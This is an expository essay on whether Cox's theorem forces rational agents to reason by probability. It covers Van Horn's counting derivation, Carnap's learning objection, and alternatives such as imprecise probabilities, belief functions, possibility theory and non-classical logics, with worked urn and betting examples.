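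An agent could object that it only ever considers twelve players and has no unused symbols. Van Horn replies that it would be artificial to forbid an agent to define a new symbol or to consider two unrelated problems together. This reply is persuasive for a general reasoner, but like Halpern's uniform rule, it does not bind the boiler monitor.

Van Horn's theorem does not require plausibility to be a number, but it applies only to agents whose information is already in propositional form. Suppose a commuter has no idea whether a late train is more or less plausible than a rainy afternoon. If her premise contains nothing about either, renaming makes the two equally plausible. But she may know a good deal about trains and the weather that she cannot write down as formulas. Her beliefs are therefore comparable mainly because the theorem requires everything she knows to go into the premise. Van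 Horn asks whether background information might include mere propensities for things to go together, but leaves the question open.

### The premise takes over from the prior

Cox's theorem lets one doctor start from a disease rate of 1% and another from 30%. Under the counting rule, two agents with the same premise must have the same plausibilities, so the doctors can start from different rates only if their premises differ.

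Cox's own example of the dog and the mammal shows how this works. The counting rule gives probability 1/2 to a single symbol when the premise contains nothing about it. But an agent that knows dogs are mammals must include that in the premise, which leaves three cases: the animal is a dog, a mammal that is not a dog, or not a mammal. It is then a dog with probability 1/3 and a mammal with probability 2/3. If it is a mammal, the probability that it is a dog is 1/2, not the certainty that Cox found absurd.

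If the premise also includes the fact that poodles are dogs, with a new symbol for "this animal is a poodle", there are four cases: a poodle, another dog, another mammal, and none of these. The probability that the animal is a dog rises from 1/3 to 1/2, though the agent has learned only something about the word "poodle". If the agent had defined a poodle as a dog with a curly coat, and allowed any animal to have a curly coat or not, there would have been six cases, two of them dogs, and the probability would have stayed at 1/3. The four requirements determine the probability for each premise, but not which premise describes what the agent knows.

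Van Horn discusses a puzzle where this sensitivity to detail is welcome. Joseph Bertrand imagined three boxes with two drawers each. One box has gold coins in both drawers, one has silver in both, and one has gold in one drawer and silver in the other. You open the first drawer of the second box and find gold. If you count only the possibilities for that box, the other drawer holds gold in one case out of two. The count changes when you include the contents of the other two boxes. If the second box is the all-gold one, there are four cases, because the other boxes can be in either order and the mixed box can have its gold in either drawer. If the second box is the mixed one, there are two cases, because only the order of the other boxes can vary. The other drawer therefore holds gold in four cases out of six, which matches the 2/3 given by Bayes' rule.

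Van Horn's first explanation of unequal probabilities is that equally probable cases at the finest level of description can add up to unequal ones at a coarser level. In Bertrand's puzzle the finest level is clear because the story specifies every box and drawer, but there is no such story for the animal.

### Ninety-nine heads

Suppose a coin will be tossed 100 times, and let h₁ to h₁₀₀ stand for heads on each toss. If the premise contains nothing else, there are 2^100 truth assignments. After 99 heads, only two remain, and the last toss is heads in one of them, so the probability of heads on that toss is still 1/2. Irrelevance gives the same result without counting, because a record of the first 99 tosses shares no symbol with h₁₀₀.

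The philosopher Rudolf Carnap considered this measure in his search for a logical theory of probability and rejected it for this reason. In a passage that Van Horn quotes, he wrote that adopting it would amount to the principle "never to let our past experiences influence our expectations for the future". He preferred a measure he called c*, which raises the probability of another head to 100/101 after 99 in a row. But he did not claim that c* was fully adequate, and he later proposed a family of measures that differ in how quickly probabilities change with experience.

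Van Horn's reply follows Jaynes, who thought that different prior information leads to different ways of learning from experience and that no general rule exists. Someone who expects the hundredth toss of a coin to resemble the others believes that the tosses have something in common, such as a bias in the coin. Van Horn puts such beliefs in the premise, whereas Carnap left them out of the evidence and built them into the measure.

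A small version of his construction shows that counting then allows learning. Suppose the premise is that the coin is two-tailed, fair or double-headed, and that every toss ends in one of two hidden states. With the fair coin, one state gives heads and the other tails. With the double-headed coin both give heads, and with the two-tailed coin neither does. For two tosses, the cases are:

| Coin | All cases | First toss heads | Both tosses heads |
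|---|---|---|---|
| Two-tailed | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Double-headed | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 6 | 5 |

The first toss lands heads with probability 6/12, or 1/2. After one head, the next toss lands heads with probability 5/6. The irrelevance requirement no longer applies, because the premise now links every toss to the same coin.

In Van Horn's general version, the bias can be 0, 1/K, 2/K and so on up to 1. Every toss ends in one of K hidden states, and if the bias is k/K, k of those states give heads. Each bias gets a probability of 1/(K + 1), and as K grows, the predictions approach those of c*. Counting produces only fractions, so Van Horn treats continuous quantities as limits, as Jaynes recommended. For example, he takes a point in a unit square that is known to lie below y = x² and calculates the probability that it also lies below y = (1 − x)². Dividing the square into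 ever smaller cells and counting them gives a probability that tends to 1/4. He says that quantities without an upper or lower bound need further work.

The reply answers Carnap's objection as he stated it. An agent that counts truth assignments can learn from experience, and Carnap's preferred measure was not neutral, because it contained an assumption about how tosses are connected. But the agent cannot discover that connection by watching the coin. If its premise doesn't link the tosses, no run of heads will change the probability of heads on the next toss. Someone has to supply the link before the first toss, and Van Horn's requirements don't determine what it should be.

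How the agent describes the coin also affects how fast it learns. Suppose the premise distinguishes fair silver coins from fair copper ones. There are then four kinds of coin and 16 cases for two tosses, of which 8 begin with heads and 6 have heads both times. After one head, the probability of another is 3/4 instead of 5/6. Van Horn could rightly say that the metal is extra information, but a statistician would get the same result by openly choosing to give the fair coin twice the prior probability of each of the others.

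Van Horn concludes that probability is the uniquely determined extension of classical propositional logic. This holds once the premise is fixed and his four requirements are accepted. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) describes modern probability as the best available tool for quantified inductive reasoning, but states that inductive reasoning "has not been formalized in any universally accepted way".

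Davis (2013), in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, criticized such theorems on more practical grounds, arguing that they establish that some probabilistic model exists, but not that a useful one does. In Van Horn's construction, for example, with 100 tosses and K = 100, the premise needs more than a million conditional statements to express roughly what a statistician means by "every bias is equally likely".

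### Renaming in place of density

Van Horn took the urn idea from Clayton and Waddington, who wanted to "bridge the intuition gap" in Cox's theorem. According to Van Horn, they prove that the agent's plausibilities are dense and that F is strictly increasing, both of which Paris had to assume. Their most important new assumption is *translation invariance*, which means that renaming the symbols consistently throughout A and X leaves the plausibility unchanged. This formalizes Jaynes's principle that agents whose states of knowledge differ only in their labels should assign the same plausibilities.

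Renaming can replace the density assumption, as an urn example shows. If an agent knows only that exactly one of 1,000 symbols is true, renaming makes any two groups of the same size equally plausible. Nested groups of these symbols then form chains, as sequences of coin tosses did for Halpern, and larger urns give finer proportions. An agent that accepts translation invariance for urns of every size therefore has the chains that were missing from the dice and raffle examples.

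Clayton and Waddington also avoid the equations for F and S that take up most of Cox's proof, but they need eleven assumptions and obtain the ratio of cases only for certain urns. Van Horn could drop most of the eleven because he found a way to treat every question as an urn problem. Renaming follows from his equivalence and definition requirements, so he doesn't have to assume it.

### Best guesses in place of continuity

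Dupré and Tipler (2009), in *New Axioms for Rigorous Bayesian Probability*, kept real numbers and removed continuity, density and associativity instead. They saw no reason to assume that F is continuous when an agent may have only finitely many propositions. Their proof of the product rule takes a few lines because they require the agent to have, in addition to plausibilities of propositions, a *plausible value*, or best guess, for every unknown number it considers. In an earlier paper, *The Cox Theorem Unknowns and Plausible Value*, their examples include the temperature outside and Beethoven's weight in pounds on his fifth birthday.

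A proposition can be treated as an unknown number called its indicator, which is 1 if the proposition is true and 0 if it is false. The plausibility of rain is the agent's best guess for the indicator of rain.

The *rescaling* assumption replaces continuity and density. It requires the best guess for ax + b to be a times the best guess for x, plus b. For example, an agent whose best guess for the temperature is 20 degrees Celsius must guess 68 degrees Fahrenheit. The sum rule follows immediately, because the indicator of not-A is 1 minus the indicator of A. *Guesswork Made Precise*, which uses the word "estimate" instead of "plausible value", gives the example of a coin with heads counted as 0 and tails as 1. The values of the showing and hidden sides always add up to 1, so if nothing favours either side, the estimate for each is 0.5.

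To derive the product rule, Dupré and Tipler keep a version of the conjunction requirement. Suppose a market stall's takings go to charity if it rains, and the charity gets nothing otherwise. Their version requires that the best guess for what the charity will receive depend on the takings only through the best guess for the takings given rain. If the takings given rain are guessed at £60, the best guess for the charity is the same as if a fixed £60 were paid only if it rains. By rescaling, this is £60 times the plausibility of rain, or £15 if that plausibility is 1/4. Replacing the takings with the indicator of another proposition A gives the product rule for A and rain.

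Dupré and Tipler point out that Halpern's raffle violates rescaling. In Halpern's order of inputs, rescaling requires F(3/5, 5/19) to be 3/5 of F(1, 5/19), or 3/19, but the agent needs it to be (3 − δ)/19. The missing values no longer have to come from chains of propositions, because the agent must have a best guess for "£r if it rains" for every real number r. So even an agent that considers only the twelve players has infinitely many quantities to consider. An agent that has beliefs about who will win, but no best guesses about amounts, need not accept the argument.

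Rescaling also fixes the scale in advance. The agent that reports the squares of its probabilities reasons well by Cox's standard, but it breaks the rescaling requirement because its reports for rain and no rain don't add up to 1. And "best guess" has to mean something like an average. An agent that always guesses the median, the middle value when the possible values are put in order, obeys rescaling and converts Celsius to Fahrenheit without error, but it breaks the requirement that leads to the product rule. Suppose there are five equally likely cases, with rain in three. One stall takes £1 whatever happens. Another takes £1 in two of the rainy cases and nothing in the third. Given rain, the median is £1 for both stalls. But the median for what the charity receives is £1 from the first stall and nothing from the second, because the second takes money in only two of the five cases.

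## Which requirements can a rational agent refuse?

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and each of the other 60 is black or yellow, but an agent doesn't know how many are black. She wants to judge how plausible it is that a ball drawn at random will be black. Cox's requirements commit her to a single number, even though she has little evidence. Several schools of statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists think she can reasonably refuse to give one, and they have built working systems for agents who refuse.

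The boiler monitor has a good reason to refuse the density requirement because it never has to handle a new question. To refuse any of the other four requirements, an agent would have to disagree with the theorem's assumptions about what belief is or about the logic of the propositions.

### A range instead of a number

The *lower probability* of an event is the smallest probability it has under any mixture the urn could contain, and its *upper probability* is the largest.

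| Event | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | 2/3 |
| Black or yellow (not red) | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow (not black) | 1/3 | 1 |
| Green (impossible) | 0 | 0 |
| Not green (certain) | 1 | 1 |

If the agent uses the lower probability as her plausibility, she has one number for each event but breaks the negation requirement. Black and green both get 0, but "not black" gets 1/3 and "not green" gets 1. S(0) would have to be both 1/3 and 1, so no function S exists. Upper probabilities fail too, because black and "black or yellow" both get 2/3 while their negations get 1 and 1/3.

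If she reports both numbers, her range for an event again determines her range for its negation. A range from l to u becomes 1 − u to 1 − l, so 0 to 2/3 for black becomes 1/3 to 1 for "not black". But she has given up the number requirement. Van Horn concluded in his 2003 guide to the theorem that the two requirements are linked, since an agent whose plausibilities for A and not-A vary independently needs two numbers to describe her uncertainty about A.

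An agent with ranges cannot always compare two events. The range for black runs from below 1/3 to above it, so she finds black neither more plausible than red, nor less plausible, nor equally plausible. George Boole, whose algebra Cox used for "and", "or" and "not", might have sympathised. In 1854 he thought it "unphilosophical" to claim that the strength of an expectation, viewed as an emotion, could be measured by a numerical standard (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*). Jaynes admitted that partially ordered plausibilities may be reasonable but, as Van Horn notes, argued on pragmatic grounds that all plausibilities should be comparable. Those grounds may be enough for someone designing a robot, but they don't make the agent with ranges irrational.

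Bayesians often reply that belief can be measured like length. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) assumes a supply of "standard events" that serve as units, as centimetres do. For example, a second urn might hold balls numbered 1 to 90, and the agent could compare drawing black from the first urn with drawing a number no higher than k from the second. If k is 61, she finds the number draw more plausible, because at most 60 balls in the first urn are black. For smaller k, she may be unable to say which is more plausible, and the method gives a precise result only if she can always say. Measuring length also requires an object with definite edges. Cox made roughly this point when he compared probabilities to a trail of smoke, which has none.

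The choice between a number and a range affects behaviour. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No probability function p fits both preferences. The first requires p(red) to be greater than p(black), and the second requires the reverse, since yellow adds the same amount to both sides. *Decision under Uncertainty survey* (2019) makes the same argument with two urns, and notes that a Bayesian has to condemn such preferences as irrational, which some people find drastic. An agent who ranks bets by lower probability has both preferences, because red has a lower probability of 1/3 and black has 0, while "black or yellow" has 2/3 and "red or yellow" has 1/3.

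The agent with ranges can reply to Van Horn's 2017 theorem, even though it doesn't assume numbers. Counting truth assignments makes red and black equally plausible. Each of the 60 balls is black in half of the cases, so a drawn ball is black in a third of them, the same share as red. She can object that she knows the draw is random but knows nothing about how anyone chose the colours. The count treats these as the same kind of uncertainty. To express the difference, she would have to state it as a proposition in the premise, and Van Horn left open whether all background information can take that form.

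### The man behind the door

Philippe Smets, who developed the transferable belief model, rejected the negation requirement because of cases like one in *About Cox approach* (Smets, 1999). A man is behind a door, and you know only that he is male. You have some small belief that he has lung cancer. He coughs, which is common in people without lung cancer and more common in people with it, so your belief that he has it rises a little. Smets saw no reason why your belief that he does not have it should fall.

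The next day, Kathryn Laskey (1999) put numbers on the example, although she said she was not a proponent of the approach:

| | Before the cough | After the cough |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in lung cancer | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| Belief in no lung cancer | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Uncommitted | 0.049999 | 0.04999 |

The cough moves a little belief from the uncommitted part to lung cancer and leaves the belief in no lung cancer alone.

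These numbers form a *belief function*, a tool that the statistician Glenn Shafer developed from work by Arthur Dempster. A belief function divides one unit of belief among sets of possibilities, and the belief assigned to a set need not be split among its members. In the urn, 1/3 goes to red and 2/3 goes to "black or yellow", undivided between the two colours. The belief in an event is the total assigned to the event and its subsets, which here equals its lower probability.

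In *Constructive Probability*, Shafer proposed that people break their evidence into intuitively independent parts, judge each part separately and combine the judgements by formal rules. Suppose the only evidence about whether a shop was open is a witness who says it was, and he is reliable with probability 0.8. If he is reliable, the shop was open, but if he isn't, his statement is no evidence either way, so the evidence supports "open" to degree 0.8 and "shut" to degree 0. A Bayesian also needs the probability that the shop was open if the witness is unreliable, and Shafer objects that the evidence does not supply it.

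In 2004, Shafer published a comment on Van Horn's guide. According to Van Horn's later summary, Shafer objected to the number, negation and conjunction requirements. Shafer's earlier example of complete ignorance, about whether there is life around the star Sirius, shows what he wanted to avoid. An agent who divides her belief equally between "life" and "no life" gives life 1/2, but if she divides it equally among "life", "planets but no life" and "no planets", she gives life 1/3. With a belief function, she can give life 0 in both cases and leave all her belief uncommitted.

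Van Horn answered that the two lists express different information. An agent who uses the longer list knows that life requires planets, so she has no reason to expect both lists to give the same probability. This removes the contradiction, but someone who has always known that life requires planets still has to choose a list. Van Horn conceded that Bayesians have too many ways of representing ignorance and no general agreement on which is right. He thought the growing use of Bayesian methods in science showed that this was not a serious practical obstacle.

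In the 1999 exchange, Van Horn first told Smets that evidence for A is always evidence against not-A. He then realised that they were using "belief" for two different things. In Cox's framework, the lowest value means that a proposition is known to be false. In Smets's, a belief of 0 means only that nothing supports the proposition, so an agent can have belief 0 in it without ruling it out. The negation requirement is hard to deny for belief in Cox's sense, but there is no reason to expect it to hold for belief in Smets's.

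Van Horn also asked what the extra number achieves. Laskey herself preferred *higher-order probability*, in which the agent has probabilities for the possible mixtures. Suppose the agent gives equal probability to each number of black balls from 0 to 60. Her probability for black is then 1/3, the same as for an urn known to contain 30 black balls. But if she draws a black ball and puts it back, her probability of drawing black again rises to about 0.45, whereas for the known urn it stays at 1/3. Her full set of probabilities therefore reflects her ignorance of the mixture, even though her probability for the next draw alone does not.

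This is a good answer to the charge that probability cannot distinguish ignorance from knowledge, but it doesn't show where the probabilities for the mixtures come from. If the agent instead thinks that a coin toss decided the colour of each of the 60 balls, then one black ball raises her probability for another to only about 0.34. An agent who knows neither assumption to be true has to choose between 0.45 and 0.34, or average them with weights that she also has to choose.

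In *smets on cox* (1999), Snow took a conciliatory view, allowing that beliefs might have a very simple structure. If they don't, he thought, a one-dimensional description is likely to be incomplete, as a shadow loses something of the solid object that casts it. Whether belief has this simple structure is an empirical question, so an argument from axioms can't settle it. In Snow's reading, Cox showed that probability describes some crucial aspects of belief and left open whether another description would reveal more.

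### Glasses that are neither full nor not full

An agent might break the equivalence requirement because she can't work out which propositions are equivalent, but she can also reject the classical logic behind it. In *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem* (2004), Mark Colyvan argued that the theorem's logical assumptions undermine its use as proof that probability is the only coherent way to represent uncertainty. He objected to assuming the law of excluded middle, which makes "A or not-A" true for every A. According to *Limits of Bayesianism*, a post that endorses his argument, he considered the assumptions inappropriate for many domains where people are uncertain.

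Vague language provides the clearest cases. Dorr (2003), in *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, asks whether a glass that is two-thirds full is pretty full. People would hesitate to say yes or no even if they knew every relevant fact about the glass, whereas they hesitate about intelligent life elsewhere in the galaxy because they lack the facts. *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* gives a case from the history of science: when people before Newton called one thing "heavier than" another, did they mean that it had more mass or more weight?

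*Intuitionistic logic* is a well-developed alternative that does without the law of excluded middle. A reader's comment on *Probability theory does not extend logic* suggests thinking of intuitionistic propositions as open regions, which do not include their boundaries. If A is the land strictly north of a border, not-A is the land strictly south of it, and the border belongs to neither. *Limits of Bayesianism* notes the irony that Kolmogorov, who wrote the standard probability axioms, also helped to formulate this logic.

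An agent who uses intuitionistic logic can keep much of Cox's derivation. "A and B and C" still means the same however she groups it, so F is still associative and the product rule follows. The sum rule is harder to save because its proof uses S(S(x)) = x, which holds because "not not-A" is equivalent to A. In intuitionistic logic, A implies "not not-A" but the reverse can fail, so the most she can say is that S(S(S(x))) = S(x). She is free to give 0.3 to "the glass is pretty full", 0.3 to "it is not" and 0.6 to "it is or it isn't". By contrast, as Laskey pointed out, people who use belief functions accept excluded middle and give "A or not-A" a belief of 1, but do not divide all of it between A and not-A.

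Defenders of the theorem reply by restricting it to propositions that are definitely true or false, as Jaynes did for his robot. Van Horn distinguishes "Jim is over six feet tall", which someone who has only seen Jim sitting down may be unsure of, from "Jim is tall", which may be partly true even when his height is known exactly. He suggests replacing the second kind with a definite proposition, such as "Mary said that Jim is tall". This helps an agent that wants to learn about Jim's height from what Mary said, but not one that wants to know whether Jim is tall.

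Colyvan (2008) returned to the subject in *Is Probability the Only Coherent Approach to Uncertainty?*, with examples of what he took to be non-probabilistic uncertainty. A textbook on risk had claimed that uncertainty due to imprecise language is "usually relatively easy to remove with a bit of clear thinking". *Being Vague about Risk Assessment* reports Colyvan's reply that it took at least four vague terms to make this claim.

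Vagueness limits what the theorem covers, but it doesn't show which rules should replace probability. One candidate is *fuzzy logic*, which gives propositions degrees of truth. *Why I'm not a Bayesian* argues for such degrees because propositions can be vague or approximate and their meaning can depend on context, but it warns that putting all of these on one scale may oversimplify them. It also says fuzzy logic has few of the appealing properties of classical logic.

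### Propositions about an electron

Quantum theory gives a different reason to leave classical logic. An electron's spin, measured along any axis, is either up or down. Spin can't be measured along two different axes at once, and no state of the electron makes both results certain in advance. In the algebra that physicists use for these propositions, "up along x and up along z" and "up along x and down along z" are therefore both impossible, yet "up along z or down along z" is certain. This breaks the distributive law of classical logic, which would make "up along x" equivalent to a disjunction of two impossible propositions, and so impossible itself.

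Holik and colleagues apply Cox's method to this algebra, a non-Boolean lattice. They assume that an agent's plausibilities should respect the algebra of her propositions, whatever it is. A Boolean algebra then leads to ordinary probability, and the quantum lattice leads to the probabilities of quantum mechanics. The negation rule still holds, so the probabilities of a proposition and its opposite add up to 1, but the general rule for "or" fails. If an electron is certain to be up along z, then "up along x" has probability 1/2 and "down along z" has probability 0. Ordinary probability would give 1/2 to "up along x or down along z", but in the lattice that proposition has probability 1.

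The result supports Cox's general idea that rules of plausibility come from the structure of propositions. But an agent has to follow those rules only to the extent that she has to accept the logic she starts from. Holik and colleagues describe a quantum state as a collection of ordinary probability distributions, one for each possible experiment. An agent who only wants to predict the result of an experiment she has chosen can therefore keep using ordinary probability. She needs the quantum rules when she wants one system to cover experiments that cannot be performed together.

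### The weakest link

An agent who accepts classical logic and a single number for each proposition can still reject the conjunction requirement. The best-known system that does this is possibility theory, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced and Dubois and Prade developed. It gives every case a grade of possibility, with at least one case at 1, and gives a group of cases the grade of its most possible member. Someone looking for her keys might grade the possible places as 1 for the coat, 0.6 for the kitchen and 0.2 for the car. "In the kitchen or the car" then gets 0.6. The *necessity* of a proposition is 1 minus the possibility of its negation, so "in the coat" has necessity 0.4.

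For conjunction, the theory often takes the smaller of the two inputs, as the agent at the racecourse did, on the grounds that a claim resting on several steps is as strong as its weakest step. Cox's bank statement is the obvious objection, because each extra addition is another chance to make a mistake, even if it is no less reliable than the one before. Van Horn wrote that requiring a strict increase fits many people's intuition, though "there are others who disagree", and that if this requirement is dropped, the minimum is compatible with all his others.

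Another version of possibility theory uses multiplication instead of the minimum. If the keys aren't in the coat, the agent rescales the kitchen from 0.6 to 1 and the car from 0.2 to 1/3. The car's original 0.2 is then 1/3 × 0.6, where 0.6 is the possibility that the keys aren't in the coat. So F(x, y) = xy, which is continuous, strictly increasing and associative, and if there are enough cases she can satisfy density too. She breaks only the negation requirement, because "in the coat" and "somewhere" both have possibility 1, while their negations have 0.6 and 0. An agent can therefore accept Cox's whole argument for the product rule and still not reason by probability, if she refuses to let the plausibility of A determine that of not-A.

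*From Bayes' Rule to Bayes Rules* (2026) derives this kind of updating from axioms that closely follow an earlier argument for Bayesian updating. Suppose a quick look in the coat multiplies its grade by 0.3 and leaves the other grades unchanged. The three grades become 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2, and dividing by the largest gives 0.5, 1 and 1/3. A Bayesian who started from the same ratios would multiply by the same factors and then divide by the total, so the two agents agree on the ratio between any two places. They disagree about groups of places, because the Bayesian adds the members' values while the possibilist takes the largest. The paper concludes that the argument from coherence is "not special to probability". Smets also derived belief functions from a list of axioms. A proof that some axioms lead only to probability therefore has to be weighed against proofs that other axioms lead to other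 systems.

Jah (2026), in *The Geometry of Knowing*, tries to cover both systems with one list of Cox-style axioms. F must be continuous but may stay level when an input rises, and the plausibility of not-A is a fixed function of the plausibility of A that returns the original value when applied twice. Jah says that choosing multiplication for F, and requiring exclusive propositions to add, gives probability, while choosing the minimum gives possibility theory. The axioms do admit both kinds of F, since the agent at the racecourse satisfies all of them with the minimum. But that agent isn't using possibility theory, and Jah's derivation of the rule for "or" mistakenly replaces the plausibility of one proposition given another with its plausibility alone. If A has plausibility x, the resulting rule gives "A or not-A" the larger of x and 1 − x. Since "A or not-A" is certain, x could only be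 0 or 1, and the agent could never be uncertain about anything.

Jah also makes a practical case for refusal by comparing two programs that track a satellite over two days, during which the satellite manoeuvres and one sensor develops a bias. A standard probabilistic filter and a possibilistic filter that Jah helped to design both end with an error of about a metre. The probabilistic filter was overconfident even without the manoeuvre, and once it had recovered, nothing in its output showed that anything had gone wrong. The possibilistic filter kept reporting wide uncertainty and gave an earlier warning of the trouble. This is evidence against that probabilistic filter, which assumes a simple bell-shaped distribution of errors. A probabilistic filter that allowed for manoeuvres and faulty sensors might also have given a warning, so the test doesn't show that the sum rule caused the overconfidence.

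### Does any fixed rule for "and" exist?

Baoding Liu, the founder of uncertainty theory, made a more general objection. He saw no evidence that the truth values of a conjunction's parts completely determine its truth value, let alone through a twice-differentiable function. His own system uses the minimum, which is not twice differentiable. Later proofs of Cox's theorem do not require differentiability. The rest of the objection only partly applies to Cox, whose function F takes the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B, not the plausibility of A alone. But one can still ask why any fixed function of those two inputs should determine the plausibility of "A and B".

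The urn shows that, for an agent with lower probabilities, no function F can give the value of "A and B" from the value of B and the value of A given B. Let B be "red or black" and A be "red". The lower probability of B is 1/3, for the case in which all 60 other balls are yellow. If the agent learns that B is true, the lower probability of A is also 1/3, for the case in which all 60 are black. "A and B" is the same as "red", which has a probability of exactly 1/3, so F(1/3, 1/3) would have to be 1/3. With two rolls of a fair die, the chance of a 1 or 2 is 1/3 on the first roll and 1/3 on the second given the first. The chance of both is 1/9, so F(1/3, 1/3) would also have to be 1/9.

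The function fails because both inputs depend on the unknown number of black balls. The mixture that makes B least probable makes A certain given B, so the two lowest values can't occur together. Reporting ranges does not restore the function. With two separate urns of the same kind, the probabilities of "red or black from the first" and "red or black from the second" each range from 1/3 to 1, as do those of B and A given B. But the probability of the two-urn conjunction ranges from 1/9 to 1, while that of A and B is exactly 1/3.

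An agent with coarse grades has a similar difficulty. *Plausible Reasoning and First-Order Plausible Logic* (2026) describes a logic in which a plausible proposition is, intuitively, one that is true more often than not. The conjunction of two plausible propositions can be implausible, so the paper requires that a plausible proof method not always accept the conjunction of propositions it accepts. An agent that knows only that B is plausible, and that A is plausible given B, also can't tell whether their conjunction is plausible. If both chances are 0.9, the conjunction has a chance of 0.81 and is plausible, but if both are 0.6, it has a chance of 0.36 and isn't.

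One can also keep a fixed rule for "and" without using numbers. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) takes plausibilities from an abstract ordered set and considers an operation that combines them as multiplication combines probabilities. One of its conditions is that if a is not the lowest value, and combining a with b gives at least as much as combining a with c, then b is at least as high as c. This condition serves the same purpose as strict increase. It rules out taking the minimum as the operation, because the minimum of 0.5 and 0.6 equals the minimum of 0.5 and 0.9, even though 0.6 is lower than 0.9.

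Van Horn defended Cox's choice of inputs as the simplest that might work. He was not convinced by Tribus's attempt to eliminate every alternative, and admitted that there was "no completely compelling reason" to prefer Cox's choice to three others that add further inputs. At the end of his guide, he conceded that he could not make a compelling case for all of the requirements. He named the requirement that a single number represent plausibility as perhaps the most important point of disagreement.

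### Buying and selling at different prices

*Relative plausibility versus probabilism* describes probability as supplying a "uniquely coherent" framework for weighing evidence in court. This counts against people who refuse Cox's requirements only if refusing harms them, and Cox's proof doesn't show that it does. The sure-loss argument does show a harm, but it assumes that an agent has a single price for each bet, at which she will either buy or sell it.

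The agent at the urn can have separate buying and selling prices. For a ticket that pays £1 if the ball is black, she will pay nothing and will sell only for 67 pence or more. For a ticket on red, both prices are a third of a pound. To see that no opponent can be sure of taking her money, suppose that the urn contains 30 balls of each colour. Every ticket she buys is then worth, on average, at least what she paid, and every ticket she sells is worth at most what she received. Her bets therefore can't lose money on average, as they would if they lost whichever ball came out. The argument holds even if the urn contains a different mixture, because it needs only one probability function that fits within all her ranges.

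Walley (1996) compared Bayesian probabilities, belief functions and possibility measures for use in expert systems, and gave special emphasis to a theory of this kind. Its basic quantities, *lower previsions*, are the highest prices an agent will pay for uncertain rewards. De Finetti's result is the special case where buying and selling prices are equal. The sure-loss argument therefore forces a single probability function on an agent only if she has already agreed to a single price for each reward. An agent who uses possibility theory also avoids a sure loss if she buys bets on an event at its necessity and sells them at its possibility.

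An agent who uses ranges of probability can miss a certain profit when bets are offered separately. Suppose a dealer sells tickets on red for 30 pence, black for 20 and yellow for 20, each paying £1 if it wins. Together they cost 70 pence, and one of them must win, so buying all three guarantees a profit of 30 pence. If the dealer offers them one at a time, she buys red but refuses black and yellow, because her buying price for each is zero. A Bayesian who knows that 60 of the 90 balls are black or yellow would buy at least one of those two tickets, since their probabilities add up to 2/3 and cannot both be below 0.2. The agent with ranges would buy all three if they were offered together, so she misses the certain profit only when she doesn't know which tickets will be offered next. This is a real disadvantage, but a less serious one than accepting bets that guarantee a loss.

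Her prices also depend on how she learns. Dempster's rule, the usual way of updating a belief function, moves the undivided belief to whatever remains possible. If the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the 2/3 on "black or yellow" all goes to black. If she learns that it is not black, it all goes to yellow. Suppose that she prices tickets with refunds by these updated beliefs, and buys the following three:

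1. A ticket that pays £6 if the ball is black, with a refund if it is yellow, for £4
2. A ticket that pays £6 if the ball is yellow, with a refund if it is black, for £4
3. A ticket that pays £9 if the ball is red, for £3

| Ticket | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4 | +2 | 0 |
| 2 | −4 | 0 | +2 |
| 3 | +6 | −3 | −3 |
| Total | −2 | −1 | −1 |

She loses whichever ball comes out. Fagin and Halpern (2013), in *A new approach to updating beliefs*, proposed a different rule, under which she updates every probability function that fits her beliefs and takes the lowest result. Given that the ball is not yellow, her belief in black is then 0, so she refuses the first ticket, and she refuses the second for the same reason. But the rule makes some of her beliefs less definite. Her probability for red was exactly 1/3 before she learned that the ball was not yellow, and afterwards it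 ranges from 1/3 to 1. Laskey doubted both approaches. She was not convinced that Dempster's rule was justified, and found that the alternatives tended to produce intervals that were too wide and hard to narrow with evidence.

Smets separated belief from betting. When his agent has to act, it converts its beliefs into a pignistic probability by dividing each uncommitted part of its belief equally among the cases it covers. For the urn, this gives each colour 1/3. Smets argued that arguments from decisions justify using a probability function to decide, but don't show that beliefs must take the same form, unless believing without deciding is impossible. But this separation does not by itself prevent the loss in the table. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, Dempster's rule leaves no belief uncommitted, so the pignistic probability of black is also 2/3. To avoid the loss, Smets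 would have to price the refundable tickets in some other way.

Betting arguments also depend on someone being able to settle the bets. Suppose an agent gives 0.3 to "the glass is pretty full" and 0.3 to "it is not". For 30 pence each, she will sell a ticket that pays £1 if the first is true and another that pays £1 if the second is true. She loses 40 pence if exactly one ticket pays out. If the glass is borderline and both buyers get their money back, she loses nothing. Anyone who insists that one ticket must pay out is assuming the law of excluded middle, which she denies.

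### Being closer to the truth

Some philosophers have tried to argue from accuracy instead of from money lost to an opponent. On a common measure, an agent's error about a proposition is the square of the difference between her number and 1 if the proposition is true, or 0 if it is false. An agent who gives 0.7 to rain and 0.5 to no rain has a total error of 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if it doesn't. With 0.6 and 0.4, her total error would be 0.32 if it rains and 0.72 if it doesn't, which is lower in both cases. For any set of numbers that breaks the rules of probability, some probability function is more accurate whatever happens.

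The argument also applies to lower probabilities. For the three colours and the three pairs of colours, the agent's lower probabilities are 1/3 for red, 0 for black and for yellow, 1/3 for each pair that includes red, and 2/3 for "black or yellow". Whichever ball comes out, her total error is 16/9. If she had instead given each colour 1/3 and each pair 2/3, her total error would have been 12/9. As estimates of what is true, her numbers are worse than a probability function she could have adopted without learning anything new.

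Unlike the betting argument, this applies to agents who never bet. But it assumes that each number is an estimate of truth on a fixed scale. If the agent who gives 0.7 and 0.5 is only using an unfamiliar scale, the measure penalises only her choice of units. Someone who reports that black has a probability between 0 and 2/3 has given a range, not a single estimate. Comparing her with a Bayesian requires a rule for scoring ranges, and a rule that treats the lower end as her best guess assumes that she has one, which she denies.

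## Can an agent with limited computing power meet the requirements?

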